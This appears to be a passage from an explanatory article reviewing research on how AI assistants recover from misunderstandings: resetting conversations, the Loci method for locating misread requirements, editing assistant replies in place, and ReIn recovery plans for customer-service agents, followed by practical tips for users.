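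*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compares ways to undo the influence of a conversation in which a user has pressed a false claim. Telling the model to reset restored its normal behavior in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Having the user take the claim back also worked in 2, and asking the model to verify its own answer worked in 3.

Deleting the conversation worked in all 14 combinations, which was nearly guaranteed because it returns the model to the situation the researchers used for comparison. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11 combinations, and rebuilding only the facts worked in 12. These two methods are more useful because they keep some of the information that deletion would lose.

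*ACR* (2026) includes a more selective method for agents that get stuck. A model rewrites the history, cutting runs of three or more similar failed actions and repeated searches of empty rooms, but keeping anything the agent discovered. Repeated failures are easy to recognize, but a misunderstood request leaves no such pattern. The experiments that blanked out assistant turns one at a time found no reliable sign of which turns did harm.

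### Finding the misunderstanding

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis present Loci, a method for estimating which earlier misunderstanding caused a failure. In their example, an assistant asks what departure time works, the user replies "Not before 6 p.m.," and the assistant stores "before 6 p.m." The conversation still contains the user's real words, but the assistant's list of requirements now excludes the right flight, so every suggestion will be wrong. When the user rejects one, the assistant can't tell from the rejection whether it misunderstood the time, the price or the number of stops.

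Loci considers every flight that the user might want. If the user wants the 7 p.m. flight, for example, the stored departure time must be wrong. A requirement's corruption score is the total probability of the flights that it rules out:

*c*ᵢ = Σ *b*(*x*) · [1 − ℓᵢ(*x*)].

Here *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants flight *x*, given the stored requirements and the rejection. The term ℓᵢ(*x*) is 1 if the flight meets stored requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't.

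If exactly one requirement is wrong, Loci can simply count. This shortcut assumes that all flights start out equally likely, that all the requirements are equally reliable, and that no mistake is likelier than another. For each requirement, Loci counts the flights that would become possible if the assistant dropped that requirement alone. Suppose dropping the departure time would restore 6 flights, dropping the price limit would restore 3, and dropping the demand for a nonstop flight would restore 1. The chances that each is at fault are

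6/10 = 60%, 3/10 = 30% and 1/10 = 10%.

More than one requirement may be wrong, so the full method also considers flights that fail several. For each stored requirement, it multiplies a flight's starting probability by ρ, the requirement's assumed reliability, if the flight meets the requirement, and by (1 − ρ)*q* if it doesn't. Here *q* reflects how well a mistake would explain the stored requirement. With ρ = 0.9 and *q* = 1, each failed requirement makes a flight nine times less likely.

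If we add nine flights that fail both the price limit and the nonstop requirement, together they carry as much weight as one flight that fails a single requirement, and that weight counts against both. The scores become 6/11, 4/11 and 2/11, or about 55%, 36% and 18%. They add up to more than 100% because two requirements can be wrong at once. If another flight met all the stored requirements, it would carry as much weight as nine flights that fail one, and the scores would fall to 30%, 20% and 10%, because the assistant may have understood everything and picked the wrong flight.

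Loci next decides what to do about the requirement with the highest score:

- **Keep.** If the score is low, the assistant continues with its list unchanged.
- **Verify.** If the score is in the middle, the assistant asks the user to confirm the requirement and drops it if the user says no.
- **Remove.** If the score is high, the assistant drops the requirement without asking.

For example, if the thresholds were 20% and 80% and the departure time scored 55%, the assistant would ask, "Do you want to leave before 6 p.m.?" After verifying or removing a requirement, Loci moves on to the next one. Removing a requirement avoids a question, but if the requirement was correct, the user would have to supply it again.

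### How much Loci helps

Morosini and colleagues mainly tested Loci on the game 20 Questions, in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. In one version, they planted misunderstandings so they knew where the errors were. When each turn had a 50% chance of an error, Loci's top candidate was a real error 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the counting rule and 54.9% for a random choice. At a 10% chance, Loci and the counting rule were both right about half the time, so Loci improves on the counting rule mainly when errors are common.

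In a freer version, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions and played the user, and misunderstandings arose without being planted. The table shows how many further questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed on average after its first wrong guess.

| Method | Animals | Food | Objects | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 43.7 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 20.1 |
| Verify the latest answers first | 19.7 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
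| Loci, always verifying | 12.1 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Loci, choosing to keep, verify or remove | 10.6 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 4.0 |

The paper's headline result, a 46% to 79% cut in recovery cost, compares the last row with the second, which was the strongest rival in every category. Part of this cut came from Loci's option to keep or remove a suspect without verifying it, while the rival had to verify every one. When both always verified, Loci's advantage was 35% to 50%, which better measures the benefit of finding the error. Repeating the test with Qwen3-8B on 87 failed conversations gave similar results.

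When Llama ranked its own likely errors, recovery took an average of 21.2 steps, compared with 12.5 for Loci when both always verified. Llama's ranking was no better than simple rules such as checking the latest answers first.

Restarting did so badly partly because the assistant could misunderstand the user again. Another test used requests for hotels, restaurants and attractions, with planted errors. There, the assistant understood every answer correctly after the failure, and the user had stated all the requirements in two or three turns on average. Restarting took 3.17 further steps, fewer than any rival except Loci, which took 2.63. Removing Loci's suspects without asking took 2.13. Starting over seems reasonable when the user can restate everything quickly and the model is likely to understand it the second time.

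Loci needs a finite list of possible targets that includes the right one. A set of flights or hotels provides such a list, but a request for a wedding speech doesn't. Morosini and colleagues suggest a model could generate the candidates during the conversation, but they haven't tested this. They also assume the user wants the same thing throughout and every verification gives a correct result. If the user changed their mind, a sound requirement would look like a misunderstanding.

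The method also targets misunderstandings of what the user wants, which the user can usually confirm. It would help less with factual errors the user can't check from memory, such as a wrong date.

### Editing the assistant's reply

A user who knows what is wrong can correct the assistant's reply directly. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in which the user edits the faulty words in the assistant's last reply and deletes whatever depended on them. The model then continues from the edited text, which no longer contains the error. In the Thanksgiving example, the user would change "18th" to "25th" in the reply and delete the travel dates, and the model would write new ones.

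The researchers compared this with sending the same feedback in a new message. For most tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote the feedback, which described the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. It also stood in for the user and made the edits. The table shows the share of problems solved by the tenth reply for the three smaller models and by the fifth for the two larger ones. The science questions come from GPQA, with the answer options removed. In the logic puzzles, a program pointed out up to four wrong entries at a time and gave the right values.

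| Model | Science: first answer | Science: new messages | Science: edits | Logic: new messages | Logic: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 53.2% | 77.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 43.7% | 61.9% | 65.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 51.6% | 58.7% | 48.2% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.3% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 69.1% | 74.0% |

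Editing helped the larger models less on the science questions. Llama-3.1-70B solved three more of the 126 questions with editing. On logic puzzles with only two corrections at a time, it did slightly better with new messages than with editing. The science scores count a question as solved if any reply is right, so they don't show whether a model later abandoned a right answer.

Part of the benefit remains even when the history isn't edited. In another version, the researchers left the old conversation in place and put the edited reply into a new message. Gemma-3-4B then solved 51.6% of the science questions, almost as many as with direct editing, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 61.1%. On hard math problems, this version did about as well as ordinary feedback, while direct editing raised Qwen's score from 86.2% to 92.8%.

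GPT-5-mini may have done some of the repair when it rewrote a sentence. Another test therefore used feedback that identified the error without saying how to fix it. Editing still did better than sending messages, but by a smaller margin. Qwen solved 23.0% of the science questions with edits and 15.9% with messages.

### What happens to the rest of the answer

The logic puzzles let Choi and colleagues check every entry in a grid after each round of feedback. They used three measures:

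- **Keeping right content** is the share of right entries that stay right.
- **Adopting feedback** is the share of the entries named in the feedback that the model corrects.
- **Carrying it through** is the share of the other wrong entries that the model also corrects.

Suppose a grid has 12 right entries and 8 wrong ones, and the feedback names 4 of the wrong ones. If the next reply keeps 11 of the right entries, corrects 3 of the named errors and corrects 1 of the unnamed errors, the three measures are 92%, 75% and 25%. The third is the closest of the three to measuring whether a model updates whatever depended on the error.

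When feedback came in new messages, the small models kept more than 90% of their correct entries throughout. But they adopted less of the feedback as the conversation continued, and eventually corrected fewer than 10% of the errors that the feedback didn't name. With edits, they carried corrections through better in every round and adopted more of the feedback in later rounds. Even with edits, a model sometimes overwrote a correction when it reworked the puzzle.

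A long conversation history had mixed effects. When the researchers removed everything except the problem, the latest reply and the latest feedback, the models kept less of what they had gotten right, but Gemma and Llama corrected more of the errors that weren't mentioned in the feedback. This may explain why a model can seem stable in a long conversation while making little progress on its remaining mistakes.

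A judge model rated only 40.6% of the simulated editor's edits on Gemma's math answers as appropriate, and 53.9% on the logic puzzles, so a knowledgeable person might get better results. In one study, 15 people who had each written at least one academic paper revised summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing above sending messages on all five questions, and the difference was largest for how tired they felt. They rated a mix of the two highest, and several said they used messages to reorganize the text and edits to fix details.

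Most commercial providers don't let users make a model continue from an edited reply, so the researchers could test editing only on open models. Editing also requires the user to know the right answer, or at least where the wrong one begins.

### Inserting a recovery plan

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) designed ReIn, short for "reasoning inception", for companies that can't retrain a customer-service agent or don't want to change its tested instructions. Before the agent replies, a second model checks the conversation against a list of error types. If it finds one, it writes a recovery plan, which the software inserts at the start of the agent's reasoning, as if the agent had written it. The agent then continues on its own. ReIn gives the agent more guidance than adding "Wait" to a reply, which prompts a model to reconsider without identifying the error or how to recover from it.

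The table gives the six error types. The second model's list left out two of them so that the researchers could test it on errors nobody had described to it.

| Type of request | Error | Example | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Unclear reference | Adding bags to "that trip" | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Several possible meanings | Asking to "upgrade it" | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Contradiction | Keeping a thermostat and also exchanging it | No |
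| Unsupported | Action | Choosing a seat when the system can't | Yes |
| Unsupported | Option | Adding priority boarding to a flight change | Yes |
| Unsupported | Subject | Asking an airline agent for a weather forecast | No |

The plan was to file an internal report and then do what the user wanted if the request was ambiguous, or to transfer the user to a person if it was unsupported. The tests used 98 airline and retail tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 as the agents. Each conversation began with a problematic request and a reply that mishandled it. If the request was ambiguous, the user then complained vaguely, for example by saying, "That's not what I meant."

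Without ReIn, the agents almost never succeeded on ambiguous requests and succeeded on about 20% of unsupported ones. Success on ambiguous requests required filing a report that the agents' instructions never mentioned, so the near-zero score is weak evidence of how well they can clear up a misunderstanding. The instructions briefly mentioned transferring users to a person, which probably explains the higher score on unsupported requests.

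ReIn raised success rates with each of the second models tested, although the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, helped least. It also did better than adding recovery instructions to the agent's standing instructions or having the agent criticize and revise its reply. Success rates could still be low. In three runs of one airline scenario, with Sonnet 3.7 as both the agent and the second model, the agent succeeded on 5, 7 and 7 of 27 tasks.

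ReIn also helped with the two unlisted error types, sometimes more than with the listed ones. Both types needed a recovery plan that the second model already had, so the result shows that this model can recognize related problems, but not that ReIn can create a plan for a new kind of failure.

The scoring was strict enough to reject some sensible replies. One agent told a customer that it couldn't create a wishlist and offered to continue with an exchange, but was marked as failing because it didn't transfer the customer. In another conversation, a customer insisted that three passengers had been on a booking that listed one. The agent checked the record again and asked whether the others had booked separately. When the customer persisted, ReIn's plan was to pass the dispute to a person. This didn't count as a success either, though it is a reasonable way to handle a correction that may be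 false.

Kim and colleagues also tried a plan that told the agent to begin its reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience", this time without giving it a special tool for carrying out the plan. The success rate was 0%. The researchers think the agent prioritized its standing instructions. ReIn may therefore be better at getting an agent to take an available action than at getting it to acknowledge a mistake.

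### What an ordinary user can do

None of these studies tested a full set of advice on ordinary users, but their results suggest some practical steps. If the error is small and the user knows the correction, the best option is to edit the assistant's reply directly where the software allows it. Otherwise, the user can copy the useful part of the reply, correct it, remove anything that depended on the mistake, and paste the result into a new message. Telling the assistant to forget what it said is less likely to work.

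If an assistant keeps making unsuitable suggestions, the user can ask it to list the requirements it is working from, then check each one. This manual version of Loci's verification step may reveal that "not before 6 p.m." has become "before 6 p.m." Facts that the user doesn't know have to be checked against another source, such as a calendar.

When the conversation contains several errors, or the same one keeps returning, a new chat is probably better. Restating everything in the old chat leaves the wrong answers in place, and Laban and colleagues found that it works less well than starting fresh. The first message of the new chat should include all the facts the user has checked and any work worth keeping, but not the assistant's unchecked conclusions. For the holiday dinner, the user could write that Thanksgiving is on November 25, 2027, relatives will arrive the day before, and eight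 people are coming, then add the shopping list and ask for a new plan.
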